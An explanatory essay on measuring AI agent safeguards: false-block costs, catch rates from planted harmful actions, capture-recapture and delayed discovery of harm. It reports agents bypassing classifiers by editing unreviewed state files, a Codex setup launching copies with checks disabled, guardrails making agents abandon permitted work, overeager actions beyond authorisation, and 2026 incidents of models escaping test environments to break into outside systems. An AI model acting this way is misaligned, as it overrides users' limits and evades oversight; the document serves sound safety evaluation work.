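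An accepted alert is also an unreliable label. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many physicians who accepted an alert later prescribed the same drug. The researchers therefore counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override. A company could similarly check whether a user ran a blocked command by hand later that day.

Override rates also depend on how easily people can dismiss an alert. In the hospital system described in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2% and reminders stopped 1%. The three types covered different kinds of error, so ease of dismissal may not explain the whole difference.

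### What a false block costs

Checking an action takes time, whether or not the safeguard blocks it. Beno measured a median delay of 120 milliseconds for Jev 1.14. Over the million actions in the invented example, that adds up to 33 hours, though most of this delay matters little if the agents are working unattended. Cursor runs its classifier in the same connection as the agent to avoid extra delay. Gomes and McPeak found that models set to reason less were not always faster, because a model that had difficulty with the policy could take longer to reach a worse answer.

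After a false block, the agent usually tries something else. Anthropic says a false positive "costs a single retry", and Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of its denials. Their figure covers all denials, so the rate after false blocks alone could be higher or lower. *AgentGuard* (2026) gives a rough idea of the extra work. It tested 15 guardrails learned from coding agents' past failures, and the average number of tool calls rose from 21.8 to 22.7 with the guardrails on.

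If the agent can't find another way to do the task, it has to interrupt the user. Cursor's users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. In Claude Code, long sessions are more likely to be interrupted because manual prompts return after 20 blocks in total. With a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent doing only harmless work would reach that limit after about 5,000 reviewed actions on average. But manual approval interrupts people far more often. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the previous default.

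After a guardrail fires, some agents abandon work they could still have finished, and *AgentGuard* identifies this as the main remaining problem. Its reviewers found 129 runs in which the guardrails made the agent safer. The agent still completed all the harmless work in 100 of those runs, but left some undone in the other 29. In total, 55 runs lost some harmless work.

The number of tasks agents abandon depends on which actions a safeguard blocks as well as how many. An agent can often work around several refusals, but a single refusal of an essential step can end the task. Sharma and colleagues tested a safeguard called Progent that refused 23% of the calls agents were entitled to make, yet agents completed 87.6% of tasks with or without it. Another, Permission Assistant, refused only 9% of such calls, but completion fell from 85.6% to 74.2%. Auto mode reduced completion from 92.4% to 89.0%.

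A second check can reduce the number of harmless tasks a safeguard blocks. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), a safeguard flagged 26.5% of harmless calls and blocked 32.9% of harmless tasks. When a reasoning model reviewed the flagged calls, the share of harmless tasks blocked fell to 26.3%.

Evaluators can make an agent's safety score depend on whether it still completes permitted work. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) pairs forbidden requests to a shop's AI assistant with similar permitted ones. The assistant gets credit for refusing a forbidden request only in proportion to its success on the permitted ones, so an assistant that refuses everything scores zero. Neither of the two defenses tested improved this score consistently.

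A false block can also lead the agent to do something worse. In seven of the *AgentGuard* runs, the guardrails led to unsafe behavior that didn't occur without them. Ji and colleagues saw agents take a similar detour when the usual command-line tool was unavailable. The agents edited the project's state files instead, and auto mode's classifier doesn't check those edits.

Blocking harmless actions does the most damage when it leads a user to switch the safeguard off, because it then stops nothing. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Trębacz and colleagues found one configuration file that always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with its checks disabled. These users were reacting mainly to manual prompts, so this evidence doesn't show how many would abandon an automated reviewer over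 false blocks.

*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical center that withdrew a new safeguard because it produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The center then redesigned the system, which reduced the number of alerts by 75%.

### Declined card payments

Online shops make the same trade-off when they decline orders that look fraudulent. Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026) surveyed 1,278 people who manage payments and fraud for merchants. About 65% of the fraud managers put their false-positive rate between 2% and 10% of orders, mostly towards the lower end. Among members of the Merchant Risk Council, a trade association, 41% reported a rate below 2%, though only 69 took part.

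These figures are merchants' own estimates, and a reliable one would need something like Stripe's holdout.

Merchants can tolerate a much higher false-block rate than agent safeguards can, because fraud is more common than harmful agent actions. The survey's average fraud rate is 3.5% of orders. If 3.5% of attempted orders were fraudulent, and a merchant declined 83% of those and 2% of the good ones, about 60% of the declined orders would be fraudulent. With the same catch rate and false-block rate, 0.5% of the blocked actions in the invented example would be harmful.

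A false decline can cost the merchant a sale. PYMNTS's *47% of Merchants Report False Declines Cost Them Sales* estimates $50 billion in lost revenue across the industry. The loss in profit would be smaller, because merchants keep the goods they didn't sell.

Repeated declines may also drive customers away. According to Visa's *A tale of two transactions* (2024), a customer whose card has been declined more than three times is 2.5 times less likely to use it again. Visa sells fraud-detection technology, and some of those customers may have stopped using the card for the same reason it was declined, such as a lack of funds.

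### Pricing false blocks against averted harm

A company can compare the two sides by putting a price on each:

net benefit = (harms averted × average loss per harm) − (false blocks × average cost per false block) − cost of running the checks

In the invented example, 70 averted harms is the total after subtracting the 5 harms that false blocks cause. The cost per false block should therefore include only lost time, computing and abandoned work, so that those 5 harms aren't counted twice.

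Suppose the agent recovers without help after about 2,300 of the 4,000 false blocks, the same share (4 in 7) as in OpenAI's snapshot. The user has to step in after the other 1,700 and gives up on the task in 100 of those cases. The prices below are invented.

| Result of the false block | Number | Cost each | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The agent finds another route | 2,300 | $0.10 | $230 |
| The user steps in and the task continues | 1,600 | $5 | $8,000 |
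| The user abandons the task | 100 | $100 | $10,000 |
| **All false blocks** | **4,000** | **$4.56** | **$18,230** |

Beno's model costs $0.46 per thousand checks, so checking a million actions would add $460, for a total of $18,690. That is $267 for each of the 70 harms prevented, so the safeguard is worth having if the average harm would cost more than $267. At $1,000 per harm, it saves $70,000, for a net benefit of $51,310.

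Only 2.5% of the false blocks end in an abandoned task, but they account for 55% of the cost of all false blocks. The company would therefore save far more by helping users finish those tasks than by eliminating every retry.

Low precision can be acceptable at these prices. In the invented example, blocking a harmful action prevents a harm 75% of the time, and a false block causes a harm about once in 800 times. At $1,000 per harm, a correct block saves $750 on average and a false block costs about $5.81, including the harm it may cause. So blocking an action is worthwhile if it has more than about a 0.8% chance of being harmful.

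A worthwhile safeguard can contain a rule that costs more than it saves. Suppose one rule produces 1,000 of the false blocks and only 2 of the correct ones. On average it prevents 1.5 harms and causes 1.25, which saves $250, but its false blocks cost about $4,560. The company should narrow or remove it. But if the rule protects a production database and each harm it prevents would cost $100,000, it saves about $150,000 and the company should keep it.

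The calculation also has to account for users who switch the safeguard off. If false blocks led the users who do a tenth of the work to switch it off, and their work was typical, the safeguard would prevent 7 fewer harms. At $1,000 per harm, the company would lose $7,000 and save only about $1,870 on false blocks and checks. To find out whether this is happening, the company could compare how often users switch the safeguard off in the week after a false block with how often similar users who had no false block switch it off.

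## Measuring the catch rate with planted harmful actions

A company can measure false blocks on ordinary traffic, because nearly all of it is harmless. To measure the catch rate, it needs a supply of harmful actions, including ones that the safeguard allows. The invented example has only 120 of these in a million, and the company doesn't know which ones they are. With seeding, the company plants actions that it knows are harmful and counts how many the safeguard stops.

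### How seeding works

The tester starts with a harmful action, either invented or copied from a past incident, and builds the circumstances that make it harmful. To plant a harmful force push, for example, the tester needs a shared branch that holds a colleague's recent work and a user who asked for something else. The tester then gives the safeguard the session as if an agent had just proposed the push, records the verdict, and discards the command, so the push never runs even if the safeguard allows it.

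The tester labels each planted action as harmful before the safeguard checks it, so no outcome is missing. Every planted action belongs in the "harmful if run" column of the four-cell table, and the tester can count both those the safeguard blocked (A) and those it allowed (C). Planted harmful actions can't be used to measure the false-block rate or precision, because both depend on harmless actions. They also can't be used to measure how often real agents propose harmful actions.

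The tester's label can still be wrong. Trębacz and colleagues tested Codex's Auto-review on synthetic prompt injections, which hide instructions in content the agent reads. Auto-review denied 99.3% of the cases that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. When the researchers added destructive deletions and data tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%. But Auto-review had allowed most of the extra cases because it classed them as not serious enough to deny, and the researchers often agreed. A company can reduce such errors by having experts judge each planted action before the test.

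### Software errors and airport X-rays

Seeding began as a way to estimate how many errors remain in a program. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, credits the suggestion to the computer scientist Harlan Mills and describes it as borrowed from methods for counting wild animals and fish.

Suppose a program has 80 errors, and someone secretly adds 20 more. A debugger then finds 25 errors, 6 of which were planted. If planted and original errors are equally easy to find, the debugger has found an estimated 6/20, or 30%, of all the errors. That puts the total at 25 / 0.3 = 83. Subtracting the 20 planted errors leaves an estimate of 63 original errors, compared with the true 80. If 5 of the 25 errors had been planted, the estimate would have been 80, and with 4 it would have been 105. With so few planted errors, finding one more or one fewer changes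 the estimate a lot.

In *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, Cameron (2013) states that the method depends on the planted faults being representative of the real ones.

Airports use the same idea to test baggage screeners, because screeners almost never see a real bomb. Software projects a stored image of a weapon onto the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and the screener presses a button when they spot it. The idea is older than airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales trace it in *One year later* to a 1964 discussion of radar monitoring and industrial inspection.

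Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1,199,838 planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on the planted images were more likely to catch the real items. A screener's score became reasonably reliable after about 100 planted images (0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners).

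These results support using planted images to compare screeners, but they don't show that screeners catch the same percentage of real weapons. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) studied an airport where screeners caught 88% of planted images. Screeners considered 34% of a sample of the images unrealistic. Some showed a weapon where no terrorist would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The researchers concluded that the hit rate for planted images probably overstates the share of real threats screeners would catch. Planted actions could similarly identify the better of two agent safeguards while overstating the catch rate of both.

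### Anthropic's 1,053 testers

In its August 2026 study, Anthropic used planted commands to compare auto mode with human approvers. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it ran nothing dangerous. Auto mode judged the same commands.

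Auto mode blocked 937 commands, of which the testers had approved 800 and refused 137. The testers also refused 6 commands that auto mode allowed, for a total of 143.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Because both faced the same commands, we can test the difference with McNemar's test, which uses only the 806 commands on which they disagreed. If they were equally good, each would have caught about 403 of these, with a standard deviation of about 14. Auto mode caught 800, which is 28 standard deviations above 403. The gap between the catch rates is 75 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 73 to 78.

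That interval treats the 1,053 commands as independent. If the study reused a small set of dangerous commands, auto mode's 89% has a wider margin of error, because a classifier that misses a command once will probably miss it again. Anthropic doesn't give the number of distinct commands. Unless there were only a few distinct commands, the difference is still far too large to be due to chance.

The planted commands also can't show whether either reviewer could tell dangerous commands from safe ones, because a reviewer who refused everything would have caught all 1,053. Auto mode's low false-block rate on Anthropic's internal traffic shows that it doesn't refuse everything, but Anthropic reports no false-block rate for the testers in this study.

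### How a test changes people's care

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk. Some may have approved a destructive command because they correctly thought it couldn't damage anything that mattered. They were also paid to complete a task, which may have encouraged them to approve commands quickly. A developer has much more reason to stop when the same command would run on her own database.

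Other features of the study could have made the testers more careful than usual. They knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. The command was also clearly dangerous, while real dangerous commands are often harder to recognise.

Tests can also make people more alert by showing them too many harmful cases. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 in a test session, where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists had missed a much higher percentage of the same cancers during normal screening. Anthropic largely avoided this problem by planting one command per session, although that is still far more frequent than the 120 harmful actions per million in the invented example.

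Attention may also fade during a session. Anthropic's testers caught a smaller share of dangerous commands late in a session, while auto mode's catch rate stayed flat. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a similar decline among airport screeners, whose hit rate on planted images began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

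The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of dangerous commands that developers catch in their own projects. To match auto mode, they would have to catch more than six times that share, which seems unlikely for someone who approves commands by habit but possible for someone who reads every one.

### Capture-recapture

The table can also show how two reviewers could estimate the number of harmful actions when nobody knows the total. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back. If a tenth of the next catch has marks, they infer that they marked about a tenth of the fish in the lake. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* attributes the software version of this method to M. Hyman, who proposed having two people debug the same program separately and comparing their lists of errors.

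Let *s* be the number of harmful actions one reviewer finds, *t* the number the other finds and *c* the number that both find. The estimated total is:

N = s × t / c

For Anthropic's study, this gives 143 × 937 / 137 = 978, but the true number is 1,053. The estimate is 75 too low, which is unlikely to be due to chance because the standard error is only about 16.

The formula assumes that the reviewers' catches are independent, meaning that auto mode is equally likely to block a command whether or not the tester refused it. But auto mode blocked 137 of the 143 commands that testers refused (96%) and 800 of the 910 that they approved (88%), probably because some commands were more obviously dangerous to both. If the catches had been independent, they would have overlapped on about 127 commands instead of 137, and a larger overlap lowers the estimated total.

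The company mainly wants to know how many commands both reviewers missed, and the error in that number is much larger than the 7% error in the total. Together the reviewers caught 943, so the estimate implies that they missed 978 − 943 = 35. They actually missed 110, more than three times as many.

The estimated total number of errors can also be too large. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* explains that debuggers who use different techniques may find different kinds of error. Their findings then overlap too little, which raises the estimate.

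A company could apply this method to real actions. Suppose a second checker reviews the whole invented month without seeing the safeguard's verdicts, and correctly identifies 60 harmful actions. If the safeguard blocked 50 of those 60, the estimate is 100 × 60 / 50 = 120, the correct total. But if the two tend to miss the same actions, and the safeguard blocked 57 of the 60, the estimate falls to 105. The company would then think that 5 harmful actions got through instead of 20. This makes it particularly risky to use another model as the second checker, especially one from the same company.

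### Why published catch rates differ

Published miss rates for auto mode alone range from 5.7% to 81.0%. The table uses "overeager" for actions in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

| Source and safeguard | Harmful actions tested | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic, auto mode, March | 52 real overeager actions | 83% | 17% |
| Anthropic, auto mode, March | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 94.3% | 5.7% |
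| Anthropic, auto mode, August | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 89% | 11% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections, three categories | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, Auto-review | Whole sessions from MonitoringBench [Hard] | 96.1% | 3.9% |
| Ji and colleagues, auto mode | 142 unauthorised actions in ambiguous tasks | 19.0% | 81.0% |
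| Ji and colleagues, auto mode's classifier | The 91 of those that it reviewed | 29.7% | 70.3% |

In another test, the safety company Apollo Research planted synthetic attacks in real coding sessions. Auto mode's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier.

Part of the variation comes from how hard it is to tell whether the user authorised the action. A command that posts passwords to an unknown website looks wrong whatever the user asked for. But if a user says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), the classifier has to decide whether that covers a force push. Anthropic found that most of the March misses it examined were mistakes of this kind.

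The second stage of the classifier, which clears most of the false alarms, also causes many of these misses. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the real overeager actions and 1.8% of the synthetic attempts to send data out. Both stages together missed 17% and 5.7%. At those rates, using only the first stage in the invented example would let through about 8 harmful actions instead of 20. It would also add about 81,000 false blocks, or nearly 7,000 for each extra harmful action caught.

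How a company collects its test cases also affects the miss rate it measures. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions are real, which is a big advantage over invented cases, but someone had refused or flagged each one, so the set leaves out anything that nobody noticed. The tester study suggests that this makes the safeguard look better, because auto mode's miss rate there would have been 4% instead of 11% if Anthropic had kept only the 143 commands that testers refused. Anthropic also used the 52 overeager actions to tune the first stage and choose what information the classifier sees, so the miss rate on new cases could be higher.

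OpenAI's 90.3% covers unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. We can't conclude from the table that Auto-review is better than auto mode at stopping overeager actions, because the two companies used different sets of cases and nobody has shown that the two sets were equally difficult.

Counting sessions instead of individual actions can also raise a catch rate. For MonitoringBench, Trębacz and colleagues counted a session as caught if Auto-review would have denied any action in it. A safeguard that catches each harmful action half the time would catch 97% of sessions that contain five of them, if its decisions were independent. Even in a session counted as caught, the agent might have done damage before the first denial.

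### Ambiguous tasks and unreviewed edits

Ji and colleagues tested auto mode near the limits of what a user had authorised. They wrote 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Each simulated system contained similar items that the agent was supposed to leave alone. For example, a request might cover one user's stale jobs for a particular ticket, while another user had jobs with almost the same names.

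A fixed rule used the ticket number, the owner and the part of the system to determine which items each request covered. Claude Opus then labelled each of the agent's 253 changes as within or outside those limits. A human checked 50 of these labels and agreed with 44. Reversing the other six would lower the miss rate only from 81.0% to 79.6%. The labels record whether an action was authorised, but some unauthorised actions may have been harmless.

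Auto mode's classifier did not check 93 of the 253 changes (36.8%), because the agent made them through the unreviewed file edits described earlier. For example, the classifier could block the command `scancel job-dev-4819-x`, but not an edit that removed the same job from `jobs.json`.

The overall catch rate is the share of harmful actions that reach the classifier, multiplied by the share of those that it catches. Counting unauthorised actions as harmful, we get:

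91/142 × 27/91 = 64.1% × 29.7% = 19.0%

Even a perfect classifier would therefore have caught only 64% of them. A company that tests its classifier by sending it planted commands directly would miss this problem. It should also send some planted actions through the rules that decide what the classifier reviews.

The simulation probably exaggerates how often edits do this kind of damage. It kept its records of jobs and stored files in the project folder, so editing a record counted as deleting the real thing. In an ordinary project, changing a local list wouldn't delete anything from cloud storage. The gap is more serious for projects whose files control live systems, such as those that define a company's servers in code.

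The result also depends heavily on one type of task. Requests to delete stored files produced 84 of the 142 unauthorised actions, and auto mode missed 78 of them. Without those requests, the miss rate would be 37 in 58, or 64%. Ji and colleagues' confidence interval for the overall miss rate, 73.8% to 87.4%, allows for similarities between actions from the same request but not for a different mix of tasks.

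They stress that their 81.0% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used very different tasks, as with the false-block rates.

### From the catch rate to the harm that got through

If a company knows how many harmful actions its safeguard caught, it can use the catch rate to estimate how many got through. The number caught equals the total number of harmful actions multiplied by the catch rate. Dividing by the catch rate gives the total, and the rest follows:

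harmful actions that got through = harmful actions caught × miss rate / catch rate

In the invented example, the safeguard caught 100 harmful actions. At Anthropic's 17% miss rate, about another 20 got through (100 × 0.17 / 0.83).

The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so it is quite uncertain. Anthropic doesn't give the number of misses, but it must have been about 9, which makes the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate roughly 9% to 30%. The number of harmful actions that got through could therefore be from about 10 to 42. If a test finds no misses, as in an evaluation of auto mode with 720 attempted attacks, the company needs a different calculation (see "How much data rare, irreversible harm requires").

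The choice of test matters even more than the small sample:

| Test that supplies the miss rate | Miss rate | Got through for every 100 caught |
|---|---:|---:|
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | 6 |
| Clearly dangerous commands | 11% | 12 |
| Real overeager actions | 17% | 20 |
| Ambiguous tasks | 81.0% | 426 |

A company should therefore do the calculation separately for each kind of harm. Suppose 80 of the 100 harmful actions caught were overeager and 20 were attempts to send data out. At Anthropic's March rates, about 16 overeager actions and 1 attempt to send data out would have gotten through, or between 17 and 18 in total before rounding.

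The number caught is also uncertain. In the invented example, raters with 95% specificity judged 290 blocked actions to be harmful when only 100 were. If the company put 290 into the formula uncorrected, it would estimate that 59 harmful actions got through.

The formula also covers only part of the residual harm, because damage can occur even when the safeguard catches the harmful action. In full:

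residual harm = harm from missed actions + harm by other routes after a block + harm from false blocks

In the invented example, this is 20 + 10 + 5 = 35. Planting single actions measures only the 20, because the test ends before the agent can look for another route.

All of these estimates assume that planted and real actions are equally easy to catch. A larger test doesn't make that assumption safer. Suppose the company plants 1,000 clearly dangerous commands and the safeguard misses 110 of them (11%), but it misses 17% of real harmful actions. The company would estimate that 12 harmful actions got through, with a confidence interval of about 10 to 15, which excludes the true number of 20.

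The company can make the planted actions more realistic by basing them on its own incidents, including ones that nobody noticed at the time, and by placing some late in long sessions. It should withhold part of the set from the people who tune the safeguard. It can also ask engineers to tell planted actions from real ones, because if they can do so easily, the safeguard may be able to as well.

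## Harm that got through and was found late

A catch rate gives an indirect estimate of how much harm got through. A company can also look for that harm directly among the actions its safeguard allowed. Those actions ran, so there are outcomes to examine, but harm can take months to discover, and some is never discovered.

### Allowed actions with no known harm

An allowed action with no harm on record may still cause harm later, or may already have caused harm that nobody noticed or connected to the agent. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a malicious software package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but Anthropic didn't learn that its model was responsible until it reviewed old transcripts.

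Suppose the company has found 12 of the 20 harmful actions that got through in the invented example. If it treats the other 995,888 allowed actions as harmless, it mislabels 8 of them. Its catch rate then appears to be 100 / 112, or 89%, when the true figure is 83%. If it trains its next classifier on these labels, the training data will include those 8 harmful actions as examples of safe ones.

### Delay, censoring and truncation

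Discovery delay is the time between an action and the day someone discovers the harm it did. Suppose an agent publishes an access key in March, a thief uses it in July, and the company traces the break-in to the agent in August. The delay is five months, and for the first four there is no damage to find. Or suppose that in January an agent deletes a database table that only the quarterly report uses. The damage is immediate, but nobody notices until the end of March.

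A record is censored if observation ends before any harm from the action could come to light. If the company reviews its log at the end of April, the published key has no known harm. The company knows only that if the action was harmful, its discovery delay is longer than the weeks that have passed so far. Deleting logs also causes censoring. If the company keeps its logs for only 90 days, it will have lost the record of the leak by August and may never find out how the thief got the key.

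Right truncation affects lists of incidents. A list drawn up on 31 March can include the missing quarterly table, but not another table deleted the same week that only the annual report uses, because nobody has noticed that loss yet. The agent's log records the second deletion, so the company can count it among the actions whose outcome is uncertain. But nobody can tell from the incident list how many such cases are missing.

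### Break-ins that surfaced months later

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Other developers then searched their own records, OpenAI searched further back in its own, and they found several older break-ins.

| Case | Happened | Developer learned of it | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|
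| OpenAI model opens non-public Medicare files | 18 June | By 12 August | 24 September |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | April onwards | 24 July | 30 July |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | September |
| Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | Late July | 18 September |

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for unauthorised access to several government websites during internal training and evaluation. The most serious case involved the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. An internal model without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into the Medicare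 portal.

OpenAI found the breach in a review it began after the Hugging Face incident, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). On 10 September it emailed the agency that runs the portal, 84 days after the first access by the count in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Staff read the email the next day, in an inbox they checked once a day. The government's own systems had not detected the breach. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that an investigation will examine why.

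The known severity of the harm also changed after it was discovered. OpenAI said in a September email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. In a public statement 18 days later, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A company that weights harms by severity should expect its first assessments to change.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and found three incidents the next day among 141,006 test runs. It had asked its models to break into fictional companies in what it believed was a sealed environment, but a misconfiguration had given them internet access. Anthropic sent notices to the three real organisations involved on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

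That review missed some runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and found a fourth incident, from January.

Google learned of its case from Irregular, the testing firm that had also built the environment in Anthropic's incidents. CNA's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* quotes Irregular saying it notified all relevant developers in late July. Anthropic had contacted Irregular on 27 July, so Anthropic's review may have led to Google's discovery. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google confirmed the incident on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal published the story. According to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external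 firms*, Google said the event didn't warrant disclosure because the model did no damage and stopped once it detected its mistake.

These cases show that a serious intrusion can go unnoticed for months by both the developer and the organisation that suffers it. We can't use them to estimate how often a deployed safeguard misses harm, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were running without their usual safeguards. Anthropic later tested auto mode's classifiers on its first three incidents and found that they would have blocked two.

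### Why lists of known cases favour short delays

On 30 July, the oldest incident on Anthropic's list was from April, so none had taken more than about four months to find. Anthropic later added the January incident, which had taken about seven months to find. A typical delay calculated from the July list would therefore have been too short.

The problem is worst for recent months. At the end of August, a list can include a June incident only if someone found it within about two and a half months. If half of June's incidents take a year to discover, they can't appear until the following summer. Until then, the list will include only June incidents that were found soon after they happened.

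Disclosure rules can have the same effect. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment, along with six reports. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI promised the framework after confirming an incident on a German wiki, which its leadership had already known about for weeks. The six reports did not include the Medicare breach, although OpenAI had known about it for a month. Tom's Hardware explains that cases affecting outsiders go on a "Slow Track", and the six reports came from faster tracks. The published list therefore left out the kind of case most likely to have harmed someone else.

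### Correcting the count

If a company knows how quickly harms usually surface, it can estimate how many are still hidden. Let F(t) be the share of harms that come to light within *t* days of the action. Then:

estimated total = harms found within *t* days / F(t)

In the invented example, suppose that 60% of harms surface within 30 days and the company has found 12 harmful actions that got through. The estimate is 12 / 0.6 = 20, which is correct. But by chance the company could easily have found anywhere between 8 and 16, which would have put the estimate between 13 and 27.

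The company has to give every action the same 30 days for any harm to surface. If it counts on the last day of the month, an action from the first day has had nearly 30 days to cause a noticeable problem, while one from that morning has had only a few hours. If hidden harms have the same chance of surfacing each day, the company would know of only about 7 by then. Dividing 7 by 0.6 would give an estimate of about 12, which is far too low.

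The figure of 20 excludes the other 15 residual harms in the invented example, which can also surface late. If those surfaced at the same rate, the company would know of 21 of the 35 residual harms after 30 days.

### Where the delay curve comes from

Insurers have a long-established method for estimating the curve. At any moment, an insurer owes money for accidents that have happened but nobody has reported yet. Actuaries call these claims "incurred but not reported" and estimate them from how claims from earlier periods grew over time.

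Suppose the company in the invented example also has records from the two previous months. For each month, the table counts the harmful actions that got through, grouped by how soon someone discovered the harm.

| Month of the action | Found within 30 days | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two months earlier | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| One month earlier | 9 | 15 | Not yet known |
| Invented month | 12 | Not yet known | Not yet known |

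In the two earlier months combined, the count grew from 16 at 30 days to 24 at 60 days, a 50% increase. In the oldest month, it then grew by one ninth, from 9 to 10. If the invented month follows the same pattern, its 12 known cases will grow to 18 and then 20. The company would get the 60% this way, since 12 is 60% of 20.

The last step is based on a single harm discovered in the third month, so the real growth could be quite different. The table also doesn't cover harms found after 90 days. Actuaries multiply the result by a "tail factor" to allow for later claims, but they have to base that factor on older data or judgment. If a quarter of all harms took more than 90 days to be found, the true total would be about 27.

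Advertisers have a similar problem with clicks. Someone who clicks on an advertisement may buy the product a week later, so a click without a purchase may simply be too recent. Delayed-feedback models estimate two things together: the probability *p* that a click ever leads to a purchase, and the share F(t) of those purchases that happen within *t* days. A click has no purchase after *t* days either because there will never be one or because it is still to come. The probability of seeing no purchase by then is:

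(1 − p) + p × (1 − F(t)) = 1 − p × F(t)

The same model can estimate how much a lack of complaints should reassure a company. Suppose a type of deletion has a 10% chance of being harmful, and nobody has complained after 30 days. If F(30) is 60%, the chance that this deletion was harmful is now (0.1 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.1 × 0.6), or 4.3%. That is less than half the original risk, but still well above zero.

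Both *p* and F can vary with the kind of action. People usually notice a missing file sooner than a leaked key, so a company that applied one average curve to both would overestimate the harm from deletions and underestimate the harm from leaks. With only a short record, however, a company can't use the model to tell rare harms that surface quickly from common harms that surface slowly, because both produce the same few early discoveries.

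### When the curve shifts

The correction is accurate only if harms surface as quickly now as when the company measured the curve. Suppose the company installs better monitoring, and 90% of harms now surface within 30 days. It finds 18 of the 20 harmful actions in that time instead of 12. If it still divides by 0.6, it estimates 30 harmful actions and concludes that its safeguard has become worse, even though only its detection has improved.

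The opposite error, underestimating the harm, is more dangerous. If agents become better at tasks that few people check, perhaps only 30% of harms surface within 30 days. A company that still assumes 60% will find 6 harms, estimate a total of 10, and believe it has halved the harm that gets through, when the total is still 20.

The 2026 break-ins show how abruptly a delay curve can shift. Intrusions from January, April, May and June all came to light in July and August, because the Hugging Face incident had prompted reviews. The delays of about seven, three, two and two months mostly reflect when those reviews took place. A curve fitted to them would predict that developers find such incidents within a few months, but without the reviews they might never have found these. A delay curve also describes only harms that eventually surface, so it can't account for those that never will.

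### Auditing allowed actions

A company can audit the actions its safeguards allowed by selecting some and checking what they did, instead of waiting for complaints. An auditor might compare a database before and after a command, or check whether a published file contains a password. An audit can also prevent harm, because someone who finds an exposed key can cancel it before a thief uses it.

Harmful actions are too rare to find reliably with a simple random sample. In the invented example, a sample of 10,000 allowed actions would include 0.2 harmful ones on average. The company would have to check about 50,000 to expect to find one.

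It should therefore check more of the actions that look risky. It could start with those that a two-stage classifier flagged at the first stage and cleared at the second. At the rates Anthropic published in March, the invented month would have about 81,000 of these, including 12 of the 20 harmful actions. A random sample of 10,000 of them would contain about 1.5 harmful actions on average, over seven times as many as a sample of the same size from all allowed actions.

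Weaker signals help much less. OpenAI uses models to look for past conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and has found them roughly twice as likely to contain problems. In the invented example, a signal that doubled the rate of harm would raise the expected number of harmful cases in a sample of 10,000 from 0.2 to 0.4.

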